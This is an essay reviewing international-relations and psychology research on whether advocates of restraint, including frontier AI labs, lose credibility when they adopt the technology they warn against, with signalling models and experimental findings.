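# What happens to norm advocates' credibility when they adopt the technology they warn about

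## What is being claimed, and how it can be tested

Governments sometimes campaign against a class of weapon and then buy it, and companies sometimes warn about a tool and then sell it. Many observers conclude that an advocate of restraint who adopts the technology can no longer persuade anyone else to do without it. In this strong form, the claim applies whatever the advocate's motives or circumstances. It also assumes that the rule must fail if its advocate loses credibility.

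The question is current because of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes AI as potentially among the most dangerous technologies in history and Anthropic's own decision to build it as "a calculated bet". *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that heads of frontier labs were themselves calling for a slowdown in September 2026. A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit.

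Confident forecasts about hypocrisy have a mixed record. After Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden leaked American secrets, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore warned that the United States would find it harder to "act hypocritically and get away with it". A decade later, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner judged that they had exaggerated the damage. He argues that American officials often sincerely fail to see the gap between their words and their deeds, and that when they do see it, they can admit the error and promise to do better. Both the forecast and Drezner's verdict are informed impressions, and neither settles much without a clearer idea of what the United States stood to lose.

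### Norms and their advocates

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the definition that most scholars use, which is that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The standard need not be required by law. Because a norm concerns what is appropriate, people who break one usually feel obliged to explain themselves. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore measure the strength of a norm separately from how well anyone obeys it. An advocate's breach does not by itself show that the norm has weakened.

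A norm advocate, which scholars also call a "norm entrepreneur", is a person, government or company that tries to persuade others to accept a norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, became one after he witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded and those who treat them. Dunant commanded no army, so nobody could ask whether he followed his own rule. Governments and companies are in a more awkward position because they can usually buy or build the contested capability, meaning the weapon, tool or system that the norm would limit.

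Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, each with a different mechanism. In the first, emergence, advocates persuade governments to adopt the norm, often by giving an issue a new name and frame. If they win over a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm with little pressure from their own citizens, because other states praise those who conform and censure those who do not, and because leaders want to belong and to think well of themselves. Votes for women, for example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and some forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, habit and professional training sustain the norm and people stop arguing about it, just as few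 people today debate whether slavery is useful.

An advocate's own conduct should matter most while a norm is emerging. This follows from the mechanisms Finnemore and Sikkink describe, though they don't say it themselves. At that stage, advocates facing powerful states have little except persuasion to work with, and listeners have few other adopters to look to. Breaking rules does not necessarily hurt an advocate's credibility. Suffragettes smashed windows and refused to pay taxes, and Finnemore and Sikkink count such acts among an advocate's useful tools, but the suffragettes were breaking other people's rules, not the one they proposed.

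Who the advocate is also matters near the tipping point. Some states are "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, others because they have moral stature, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela when it backed the ban on land mines. France and Britain were critical in the first sense because they produced mines. A country that neither made nor used them would not have been. Owning a technology can therefore give an advocate more influence, at least when the advocate is offering to give it up.

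Once a norm cascade is under way, one defector should do less harm. The United States at first supported banning land mines and then refused to join the treaty, but the number of states behind the ban grew from 60 in May 1997 to 124 that December, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions gained support partly *because* great powers opposed them. The strong claim therefore seems overstated for norms with this much support.

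Late-stage norms can still fail. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, object that the three-stage model assumes conflict ends after the tipping point, when in practice states keep disputing established norms and sometimes abandon them. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, still treats the model as the reference point for research on how norms change, but wants to rebuild its final stage for a similar reason.

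### What an advocate can lose

"Losing credibility" can mean at least four things:

- Listeners think the advocate insincere: it never meant what it said, or no longer does.
- Listeners disbelieve its factual warning, for instance that the weapon kills indiscriminately or that the system may escape control.
- Its standing falls. Listeners may grant that the advocate is right and still refuse to take the demand from that quarter.
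- The norm itself weakens, so that fewer actors regard acquiring the capability as wrong.

A norm can gain support even as its advocate loses credibility. Suppose a country called Arden spends five years urging others to renounce a crop-killing drone, and a newspaper then finds forty of them in an Arden hangar. Diplomats conclude that Arden was never sincere. They also condemn the purchase, and three wavering governments sign the ban because the discovery has shown them how easily a neighbour could stockpile the drones.

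Philosophers have worked mostly on standing. *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) defines hypocrites as people who have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their judgements and their actions. An animal-rights campaigner who secretly eats bacon, for example, is no longer in a position to condemn others for eating steak. But her judgement about the meat industry may still be correct, and rejecting it because she eats bacon would be a fallacy. The idea that hypocrites lack standing to blame is called the Nonhypocrisy Condition, and *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* is one of a growing number of papers that try to explain why it might be true.

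Isserow and Klein do allow that the campaigner's conduct can indirectly cast doubt on her message in two ways. If she does not take the cause seriously, she may be a careless judge of its details. And if even she cannot live by her standard, perhaps it demands too much. Both points apply to technology. If a government condemns a weapon and then finds that it cannot do without one, that is some evidence that restraint is hard to sustain. It is harder to say whether a company's decision to build something it calls dangerous is evidence about the danger, and the answer depends on what else could explain the decision.

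In at least one real setting, an advocate's image worsened while support for its norm grew. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) reports two survey experiments in China in which some respondents read about racial discrimination in the United States, a country that presses others on human rights. Those respondents thought worse of the United States and better of China. They also became more supportive of policies protecting minorities and more likely to say that China discriminates against its own minorities. Gruffydd-Jones attributes this to the news drawing attention to a norm that Chinese censors normally keep out of view.

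### How advocates come to acquire what they warned about

In an open reversal, the advocate publicly drops its restraint and explains why. This need not be hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein point out that people change their moral views over time, and that a change of mind may reflect careful reconsideration.

A concealed breach is much closer to the bacon case, because the advocate secretly does what it keeps asking others not to do. Exposure should ruin its reputation. Yet by hiding the breach, the advocate also acknowledges that the norm has some force, since it would have no reason to hide conduct that everyone considered proper.

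In building to steer, a pattern frontier labs have made familiar, the advocate openly builds the technology and says that doing so lets it make the technology, or the whole industry, safer. Anthropic denies that this is a contradiction, on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless of what it does. Audiences who reject that premise will see an open breach of the norm and regard the argument as an excuse.

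These patterns should affect the norm differently, as well as the advocate. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid at all. Disputes over application are normal and usually clarify a norm, while disputes over validity tend to weaken it. *International Norm Disputes*, a later comparative study of four contested norms, supports the same distinction. An open reversal often attacks validity, because the advocate has to explain why the old rule was wrong. An advocate who builds to steer is arguing about application, claiming that restraint is right in general but that their own case is special. A concealed breach involves no argument until someone discovers it. If the distinction holds, concealed breaches should do the most damage to reputations, and open reversals should do the most damage to norms.

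That prediction could fail when companies build the technology in order to steer it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add that constant non-compliance eventually destroys a norm, even one that people still profess. If any company that describes itself as careful can claim an exception, the rule may forbid very little.

### Why a later decline proves little

Advocates often abandon restraint when rivals are already acquiring the capability, or when talks have stalled and the norm is visibly failing. If the norm then declines further, anyone who simply compares before and after will blame the advocate for damage that was already under way. Suppose forty governments observe a moratorium, ten leave during the five years before the advocate buys the weapon, and ten more leave during the five years after. Someone counting from the purchase would attribute the last ten departures to the advocate, but governments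 were already leaving at that rate, so the purchase may have caused none of them.

This is the problem of reverse causation, and there are many other possible causes. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of the field, groups the competing explanations under power and coercion, socialisation and stigma, contestation and crisis, precedent and deviance, and how far states have written a norm into law and institutions. Several of these would apply no matter who broke the rule. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, for example, trace erosion to breaches that go unpunished, and on their account a breach by a state that never advocated the norm could start the erosion just as easily.

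Publicity also distorts the record. Gruffydd-Jones examined the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, from 1979 onwards and found that it was significantly more likely to cover American racial problems after the United States had criticised human rights in China. Advocates' failings get extra attention because they advocate, and that attention comes from rivals with their own reasons for spreading the news. Breaches that nobody uncovers never enter the record.

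### What a good test would compare

The quantity to isolate is the hypocrisy cost: whatever an actor loses because its conduct contradicts its professed norm, beyond what the conduct alone would cost. Finding it takes four measurements of the same outcome, say the percentage of listeners who trust the actor:

hypocrisy cost = (advocate that abstains − advocate that acquires) − (non-advocate that abstains − non-advocate that acquires)

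If trust in an advocate falls from 60 to 35 per cent when it acquires the capability, and trust in a company that never took a position falls from 50 to 40 per cent when it does the same, the hypocrisy penalty is 15 percentage points. This is the advocate's 25-point loss minus the 10 points any adopter would lose. A researcher would have to repeat the calculation for belief in the warning, standing and support for the norm, since these may not move together.

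Gruffydd-Jones (2026) comes fairly close to this design in *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities*. In July 2019 he randomly assigned 1,313 people in India to read about minorities in general, discrimination in the United States, or discrimination in Iran. Random assignment removes reverse causation, because the state of the norm cannot influence who reads which text. The Iranian text helps show whether any effect depends on the violator being the United States, although the two countries differ in much more than their advocacy.

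The results in India were the opposite of those in China. Among Indians who read about the United States, 56.6 per cent rated discrimination in India as high, compared with 65.7 per cent in the control group, and the share who wanted discrimination to be illegal was 6.8 percentage points lower. In paired experiments in Britain, the American example raised concern about minority rights when the subject was less prominent but had no effect when it was more prominent. Gruffydd-Jones considers prominence a plausible but unproven explanation for the differences between countries. Any answer about lost credibility therefore has to specify the audience. These experiments also measured what members of the public said after reading a short text about racial equality, which is very different from a defence ministry deciding whether to buy a weapon.

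Researchers can't randomly assign which advocates acquire a technology, so case studies need other ways to judge the effect. The most useful is to examine the norm's trend before the acquisition, ideally alongside a similar norm whose advocate did not acquire the technology. Another is to examine how governments justify their conduct. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann regard a norm as eroding when breaches become widespread and other actors no longer describe them as breaches, and a historian can look for both. A historian can also check whether governments that acquired the capability later cited the advocate's example. That evidence can mislead, because a government that had always meant to buy the weapon has an incentive to blame the advocate's hypocrisy.

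## Why building the thing should cost an advocate credibility, and when it should not

When a government condemns a weapon, listeners usually assume that it neither owns the weapon nor plans to buy it, even if the government never said so. If a newspaper then photographs the weapon in a government hangar, listeners learn that the weapon has spread and that the government let them believe something untrue. Psychologists and philosophers have built a theory of hypocrisy on that deception, and it specifies fairly exactly when acquiring a contested capability should damage an advocate's credibility.

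### Condemnation as a false signal

A false signal is a statement, not necessarily a lie, that leads others to believe something untrue about the speaker's own conduct. If a minister calls crop-killing drones an outrage while her own air force owns some, she may be right about the drones but still mislead people into thinking her air force has none. The psychologist Jillian Jordan and her colleagues argue in *The Real Problem With Hypocrisy*, a New York Times essay, that people object to hypocrites because their moralising advertises a virtue they do not have.

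The theory explains why speaking up for a norm can make a person look worse. Ordinarily it counts in their favour. A shoplifter who speaks up for human rights is, if anything, slightly better than one who doesn't. But an employer who denounces racism and then discriminates in hiring looks worse for having denounced it, as Schaefer and Jeffers (2025) observe in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*. They add that people can resent hypocrisy without sharing the norm. For example, smokers also object to a chain-smoker who lectures others about smoking. An arms dealer who thinks a proposed ban is ridiculous can therefore still embarrass the government proposing it by calling it hypocritical, and has a strong motive to do so.

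Schaefer and Jeffers use a simple game to show what purpose this resentment serves. A vegan organisation wants to hire someone who shares its principles, but some applicants are committed vegans and others are meat-eaters who just want the job. An applicant receives a payoff of 1 if hired and 0 otherwise. The organisation receives 1 if it hires a vegan, 0 if it hires a meat-eater, and some amount *a* between 0 and 1 if it hires nobody. If applicants give up nothing by claiming to be vegan, they all do so, and the claim carries no information. The organisation should then hire only if the proportion of vegans among the applicants is greater than *a*.

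Now suppose that anyone who makes a false claim faces a penalty *c*. A meat-eater who lies and gets the job ends up with 1 − *c*, so lying is still worthwhile if *c* is below 1. Above 1, meat-eaters tell the truth and the organisation can believe what it hears. Indignation at hypocrites provides the penalty. Hypocrites are punished only when someone catches them, so if one false claim in five is discovered, the punishment must be more than five times the benefit of the job. People also differ in how much they mind disgrace, so the same punishment deters some hypocrites but not others. Governments and companies presumably differ just as much.

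On this account, listeners have a reason to trust an advocate less if it secretly acquires the capability it warned about, even if the warning was correct. If they forgave every advocate that did this, they could not use condemnations of a weapon to judge who intended to do without it, and sincere advocates would have no easy way to show their sincerity.

The same reasoning excuses people who admit what they do. In an experiment by Jordan and her colleagues, participants judged someone who condemned an act but admitted doing it no more harshly than someone who did it without condemning anything. Schaefer and Jeffers count this in favour of their model, because a confession cancels the signal before it can deceive anyone. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth says that advocates who own up at the outset earn less credit but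 stand to lose less if someone exposes them.

This is a second reason to expect advocates to lose the most credibility from a concealed breach. When an advocate reverses openly, its original condemnation may have accurately described its conduct at the time, and listeners have a complaint only if the advocate was already planning to buy the technology. An advocate that builds the technology to steer its development deceives nobody about the building. If only false signals mattered, safety-branded labs (frontier labs that present concern about AI's dangers as part of their identity) would lose no more credibility by building than competitors that never warned anyone. But these labs also lead people to expect that they will take more care than their rivals, or stop under certain conditions, and those expectations can turn out to be false.

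Some philosophers doubt that hypocrisy is objectionable only because it deceives. On commitment accounts, hypocrites are at fault because they don't really hold the values they invoke, even if they haven't yet broken a rule. These accounts cover a person who blames others for doing what he would have done in their place, and a country that condemns drones because it can't make them but would acquire them if it could. Piovarchy combines a commitment account with the theory of costly signals, partly to preserve the intuition that hypocrites are dishonest in some way. If the fault is a lack of commitment, confession should help less, since a company can be entirely candid about building something and still not care much about the danger.

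### What others can do with the gap

In world politics, people who point out hypocrisy usually want something. Kelly Greenhill's *Weapons of Mass Migration* examines governments, rebels and others who create or threaten refugee flows to extract concessions. Greenhill, a political scientist, uses "hypocrisy costs" for the reputational penalties that liberal democracies incur when they violate their own humanitarian ideals. Tran (2026) explains in *Book Review* that this argument implies leaders who make higher moral claims face more pressure to give way when someone tests them. Greenhill found at least 56 attempts at this kind of coercion between 1951 and 2006, and in nearly three-quarters of them the coercer got at least part of what it wanted. That figure does not isolate the effect of hypocrisy, because coercers also threaten to send more people than a country can absorb, which would worry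 a government whatever its ideals.

The cost in these cases works mainly as a threat. A government that fears looking hypocritical may follow the norm it professes, so outsiders can use its own rhetoric to put pressure on it. But Greenhill describes a "normative blowback effect", in which some democracies respond to such pressure by tightening their asylum rules instead. Tran quotes her telling an interviewer that hypocrisy costs now play "a substantially diminished role" in many cases, because governments are willing to ignore their traditional obligations. An advocate of technological restraint can likewise either give up the technology or stop warning about it.

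Busby and Greenhill (2015), in *Ain't that a Shame?*, treat exposing such gaps as one of the main ways weak actors make up for their lack of material power. They also concede that after more than fifteen years of work on "naming and shaming", researchers still had no shared account of how it works or when it succeeds.

A superpower has less obvious reasons to care about its credibility. Finnemore (2008) argues in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* that a dominant state needs others to accept its power as legitimate to use that power effectively, and only they can grant this legitimacy. Unrestrained hypocrisy erodes it, but a judicious amount can help a state reconcile its ideals with its interests. She also argues that even principles the United States repeatedly broke, such as its support for democracy and human rights, had lasting political effects.

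*The End of Hypocrisy*, which Farrell (2013) posted in full in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, is the essay behind the 2013 forecast that Drezner thinks exaggerated. Farrell and Finnemore argue that other governments had long known or suspected that the United States broke its own rules, but preferred to look away because they benefited from the order it maintained and it could punish critics. Leaked documents made it harder to look away. Once official papers had confirmed American hacking of Chinese computers, for instance, silence from Beijing would have looked like weakness. On this view, a breach harms the advocate when it becomes publicly undeniable, which may be years after the officials who matter have learned of it.

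In an exchange reproduced in *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell 2014), Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation replied that states cooperate with Washington out of interest. His best evidence is the period after 11 September 2001, when the United States departed widely from its own principles on torture and detention, yet no ally abandoned it. He quotes Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, who said that other countries work with Washington "because it's in their interest, not because they like us". Farrell and Finnemore answered that governments also answer to voters. They argued that Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, would probably have preferred to ignore American spying, but public anger pushed her into curtailing relations. In a comment below the exchange, Farrell called this reliance on public opinion a "causal bet" and allowed that one could reasonably bet the other way.

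The two sides were partly measuring different things. Germany stayed in NATO, which is good evidence that it still needed American protection but weak evidence about whether American arguments for an open internet still persuaded Germans. An advocate that can offer money or protection may keep its partners even after it can no longer persuade them. Most advocates of restraint have much less to offer than the United States. Farrell and Finnemore themselves defend hypocrisy in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, as a middle course between a United States without ideals and one that refuses to work with any government that behaves badly.

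### How an advocate might win belief back

An advocate that has already built the technology can't prove its sincerity by repeating the warning. It needs a costly signal, an act that listeners believe because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to copy. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms by when and how the sender pays:

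- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a pledge to test AI models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start. Building facilities to evaluate AI systems is an example.
- Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the use of chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can recover them depending on how it behaves later. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

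An expensive safety measure is evidence of a company's sincerity only to the extent that sincere companies are more willing to pay for it than insincere ones. A rich company that cares nothing for safety can afford a testing laboratory, and may want one for publicity.

The report's best-known passage compares two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had seemed to set off a rush among competitors, while Anthropic had held back its own model, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. The report treated this delay as an installment cost that showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid cutting corners. Helen Toner, one of the report's co-authors, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Axios (2023), media coverage named the report as one source of tension between the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board removed Altman that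 November, but he soon returned.

The delay was moderately good evidence of sincerity. Anthropic gave up an early lead, which a company interested only in sales would have been reluctant to do, although a company with an unfinished product would also have waited. In April 2026 it made a related choice when it published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected technology partners got access instead, so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic again gave up revenue, but anyone who thinks it broke the norm by building the model will give it limited credit for restricting access afterwards.

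### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a company warns about a technology, and listeners think it equally likely to be sincere or insincere. It then starts building. Listeners believe that a sincere company would do this with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.9. Their new estimate is:

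P(sincere | builds) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

Confidence in the company falls from 50 per cent to 31. It does not collapse, because listeners think some sincere companies would build too.

Suppose the company persuades them that a sincere actor might well build in order to steer the technology, so they raise the probability that such an actor would build from 0.4 to 0.8. Their estimate that the company is sincere becomes 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, and they learn almost nothing from its decision to build. The argument also makes abstention weaker evidence of sincerity. Refusing to build would now raise the estimate to only 0.67, rather than 0.86 with the original numbers.

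A costly signal can restore credibility even if listeners reject the argument for building the technology in order to steer it. A 0.31 probability that the company is sincere equals odds of about 4 to 9. If the company does something that a sincere company is five times as likely to do as an insincere one, the odds rise to 20 to 9, a probability of about 0.69. If a sincere company is only 1.2 times as likely to do it, the probability rises to about 0.35.

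These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. A lab's critics and defenders can agree on what it built and still disagree about whether a sincere lab would have built it with probability 0.4 or 0.8, so more evidence of building will not settle the dispute.

None of this settles whether the warning is true. Suppose listeners would put the chance of serious danger at 30 per cent based on the published tests alone, and the company's warning raised their estimate to 50. If they now conclude that the company would have issued the warning whatever the facts, they should return to 30. They should go below 30 only if they think the company knows more than they do and has built the technology because it privately considers the risk small. Companies also build out of rivalry, greed or overconfidence, and the more plausible those motives are, the less listeners can infer about the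 danger from the decision to build. Even a company that proves its sincerity may be wrong about the danger.

### Insiders and bootleggers

Building a technology can, in theory, make a warning about it *more* credible. A manufacturer normally gains by calling its product safe. If it calls the product dangerous, it invites regulation, lawsuits and lost customers, so listeners might reasonably take the warning as a sign that it is sincere. American courts admit some hearsay on similar grounds, since people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Insiders are also better informed. A government that has tested a weapon knows what it does, whereas an advocate who has never touched one is less compromised but has less evidence.

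The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic reason for suspicion in 1983. Baptists in the American South argued for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they made money when their legal competitors were closed. The equivalent in technology is a company that already has a dangerous system and calls for a licence that it can afford but newcomers can't. The company loses little by warning about the danger, and the warning may even advertise how powerful its product is.

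One company can contain both groups, frightened researchers and delighted lobbyists. It helps to consider the rule the company wants, as well as its warning, and whom that rule would burden. A rule that would burden the advocate more than its rivals is hard to explain as bootlegging. Yandle's account is also about why laws pass, and it leaves open whether they are good. Closing liquor shops on Sundays, for example, might reduce drinking no matter who profits.

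### Hypocrisy that binds, and criticism that misses

The political theorist Jon Elster thought that insincere arguments could still improve the conduct of the people who make them, and called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who want something for selfish reasons have to defend it in public debate with a principle that others might accept. They must then apply it consistently, even when it works against them. They also have to ask for somewhat less than they want, because everyone would see through a principle that fit their interests too neatly. A company that promoted licensing to keep out newcomers would then find it awkward to refuse the licence conditions for its own next model.

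Elster's mechanism works only if an audience notices inconsistency and punishes it, as the vegan organisation did. If Greenhill is right that many governments have become willing to ignore charges of hypocrisy, the mechanism will constrain them less.

Millar (2024), in *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, worries instead that charges of hypocrisy direct attention to the wrong thing. She cites a 1954 letter to the *New York Times* that condemned the Soviet Union's hypocrisy in ratifying the Genocide Convention. The writer was outraged by Soviet mass killing but, by framing the complaint as hypocrisy, ended up criticising the Soviet Union for joining a treaty against genocide, which the United States did not ratify until 1988. Similarly, a lab that warns about AI and builds it could satisfy a demand for consistency by keeping the product and dropping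 the warning, which few of its critics would consider an improvement.

Millar also argues that accusing an advocate of hypocrisy implicitly endorses the principle at stake. When an Iranian foreign ministry spokesperson mocked President Biden's human rights record in 2022, he was appealing to standards that Iran had opposed. If she is right, opponents who make this accusation may unintentionally strengthen the advocate's norm. She adds that the charge is particularly effective against people who want radical change, because they still have to live in the world as it is, as climate campaigners do when they use fossil fuels. An advocate may similarly have been unable to avoid acquiring a technology, although a company that chose to enter an industry has a weaker claim to that excuse than a campaigner who takes a bus.

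### Where the predictions part

The theories' predictions differ most clearly when an advocate is open about building the technology. If people punish false signals, the advocate should lose no more trust than a competitor that builds it and never warned anyone, but if they punish a lack of commitment, the advocate should lose more, however candid it is.

Farrell and Finnemore expect an advocate to lose credibility with governments after public proof of a breach, where the advocate depends on persuasion and foreign voters are angry. Cohen expects little change in how governments that need the advocate behave. Treaty votes and purchases test these predictions better than expressions of outrage, because governments can express outrage without giving anything up.

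The insider and bootlegger theories predict different behaviour. A sincere insider should accept rules that hurt its own business, even when they spare its rivals. A bootlegger should lobby for rules that burden newcomers and against rules that would constrain it. Elster would expect earlier warnings to constrain even the bootlegger, so companies that once called for limits should accept stricter ones than similar companies that never did. Greenhill's idea of blowback suggests that, under enough pressure, these companies will abandon their warnings before they accept stricter limits.

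The strong claim requires the norm to weaken as its advocate loses credibility. Millar's argument allows the norm to survive, because accusers keep appealing to it. Critics' demands should show which is happening. If they insist that the advocate stop building, they are still applying the norm, whereas if they claim the same freedom to build, the norm is weakening.

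## Experiments on people, companies and governments that break their own rules

Psychologists have mostly studied hypocrisy in private life, using invented characters who download music or dodge jury duty. The stories are artificial, but they let researchers keep a character's conduct the same and vary only what the character said about it beforehand. Researchers can't do that with a real arms purchase. More recent experiments apply the method to climate advocates, companies, and governments accused of breaking international law.

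### Admitting a lapse

Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale ran five online studies for *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) to test the theory that hypocrites offend by sending a false signal. They first had to show that condemnation sends a signal. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes how 619 participants read about four possible misdeeds, including a runner taking performance-enhancing drugs and a student cheating in a chemistry exam. Either the character they would later rate or someone else condemned the misdeed. Participants thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if the story didn't reveal how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than denying it did.

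The first study also supports a common shortcut for measuring the hypocrisy penalty. Most experimenters leave out people who abstain and compare a hypocrite only with someone who did the same thing without preaching, because estimating the full four-group difference with equal precision takes about four times as many participants. The shortcut is roughly accurate if people who know that someone abstains think no better of them for also preaching, which was true of Jordan's participants.

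In the third study, 451 participants rated characters who illegally downloaded music, tried to get out of jury duty, ignored a mother's phone call or wasted paper. On a combined scale of qualities such as honesty and likeability, characters who had said nothing beforehand averaged 44.8. Those who had falsely denied such behavior averaged 36.2, and those who had condemned such behavior averaged 32.1. Hypocrisy therefore lowered the average rating by 12.7 points, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary), which is a large effect in social psychology.

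The evidence that people dislike hypocrites more than liars is a gap of only four points in the original study. In a replication with 338 participants, silent wrongdoers averaged 46.7, liars 36.1 and hypocrites 34.6. The penalty for hypocrisy was almost as large as before, but the gap between hypocrites and liars was no longer statistically significant. The replication was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

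In the fourth study, "honest hypocrites" escaped the extra penalty by admitting what they did. In the fifth, Jordan and her colleagues tested whether confessing to something else would work as well. Participants did not forgive the hypocrisy when the hypocrite admitted to an unrelated but equally serious misdeed. By the same logic, if Arden's government is hiding forty crop-killing drones, it won't regain trust by admitting that it overspent its defence budget.

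These results support the prediction that openness removes the extra penalty, at least for minor failings by private individuals. A later review, *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?* (Jordan and Sommers, 2022), likewise concludes that hypocrites only sometimes incur the penalty. But someone who admits to occasionally downloading music is admitting a lapse, whereas a company that raises billions of dollars to build a technology does so deliberately and usually maintains that its decision was right.

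### Defending an exception

*On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that people can judge a speaker who openly defends his own misconduct more harshly than a hypocrite who condemns it. The paper reports six studies with 3,545 participants in total. In the first, 1,021 participants read an interview with Matthew Johnson, a fictional candidate for local office from their own party. In one version he said it was never okay for a politician to lie, and in the other he called lying a complicated issue and said it was sometimes okay. All the participants then learned that he had made a false claim about where his campaign money came from.

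Participants considered the absolutist Johnson more hypocritical, but they were more willing to vote for him and rated him about half a standard deviation more moral. The advantage in morality ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations across the first five studies. It held even among participants who believed that lying was sometimes okay.

Huppert and colleagues explain this by what listeners expect the candidate to do next. The flexible candidate seemed less hypocritical, which helped him, but he also seemed more likely to lie again, which hurt him over four times as much. That comparison comes from a statistical breakdown of ratings that the same people gave at the same time, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised result. Two further studies measured opinions before and after participants learned of the lie. Opinions of the absolutists fell, so hypocrisy did hurt them,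 but they had started so far ahead that they still finished ahead.

Many people seem to anticipate this. Of 154 people in a university laboratory, 10 per cent privately believed that lying was never okay, but 29 per cent would say so in public to gain trust. In a summary of the research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert reports that American local officials also expected constituents to trust them more if they preached absolute honesty and then lied than if they admitted to flexible views. Speakers who said that lying was "rarely" okay still struck people as hypocritical when they lied, but were penalised somewhat less than those who said "sometimes".

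These findings and Jordan's look inconsistent because the speakers concede different things. An honest hypocrite admits doing something but still says that it is wrong, which leaves the norm intact, whereas the flexible candidate says that the act is sometimes right. An advocate that builds a technology to steer its development does some of both, since it says that the technology is dangerous but that its own decision to build is justified. Jordan's results suggest that the advocate should avoid the extra penalty, while Huppert's suggest that the justification could count against it.

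But Huppert's result may apply less to weapons and software than to honesty. A politician who says lying is sometimes okay gives voters a reason to doubt everything else he says, whereas a company that considers it acceptable to build a dangerous technology gives no comparable reason to doubt its word.

### Surprise, competence and regret

Whether people see hypocrisy also depends on what they expected. Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty tested this in experiments described in Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023). Participants read about Cody, who opposed the death penalty either because it was wrong or because it was too expensive, and then voted to allow it. They rated him as more hypocritical when his objection had been moral. In that case, they had also thought his view harder to change and found his vote more surprising.

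To test whether behavior must involve morality to seem hypocritical, the researchers described a man who praised chocolate ice cream and then served vanilla at a party. Participants found him more surprising and more hypocritical if he had been a diehard chocolate fan than if he had been lukewarm. In another experiment, an opponent of capital punishment voted for it after happening to attend a talk by its supporters. Participants found him less hypocritical than when he cast the same vote without that explanation.

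An advocate that reverses openly should therefore benefit from pointing to new information, and one that always said it would build the technology should seem less hypocritical than one that swore it never would. But these experiments measured how hypocritical people seemed, and Huppert's candidates show that someone who seems less hypocritical can also be trusted less. Teeny warns against excusing a politician who changes position so often that nobody is surprised.

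In four studies, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that participants judged competent people more harshly for hypocrisy because they saw the gap between words and deeds as more deliberate and self-interested. This held even when the competence was unrelated to the misconduct. If the pattern extends to organisations, a technically brilliant company will struggle to convince people that a broken promise was an oversight.

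Expressing regret seems to help only if listeners expect the conduct to stop. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* reports an experiment in which about 250 participants read about a chairman who expressed guilt, shame or neither over a decision. When the story was about redemption, 62 per cent of those who read about guilt believed he would not make the same decision again, compared with 81 per cent for shame and 28 per cent for neither. When the story suggested a recurring pattern, no more than 10 per cent in any group believed this. An advocate that regrets having to build the technology but plans to continue is in the same position as the chairman in the second story.

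### Climate advocates and their own emissions

Climate researchers who fly to conferences are a closer parallel to advocates of technological restraint, because they ask others to give up something they use themselves. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber surveyed about 3,000 Americans for *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016). Participants read randomly assigned stories about fictional researchers, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). They found a researcher who used little energy at home much more credible than one who used a lot. This difference in credibility strongly affected participants' stated intentions to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport.

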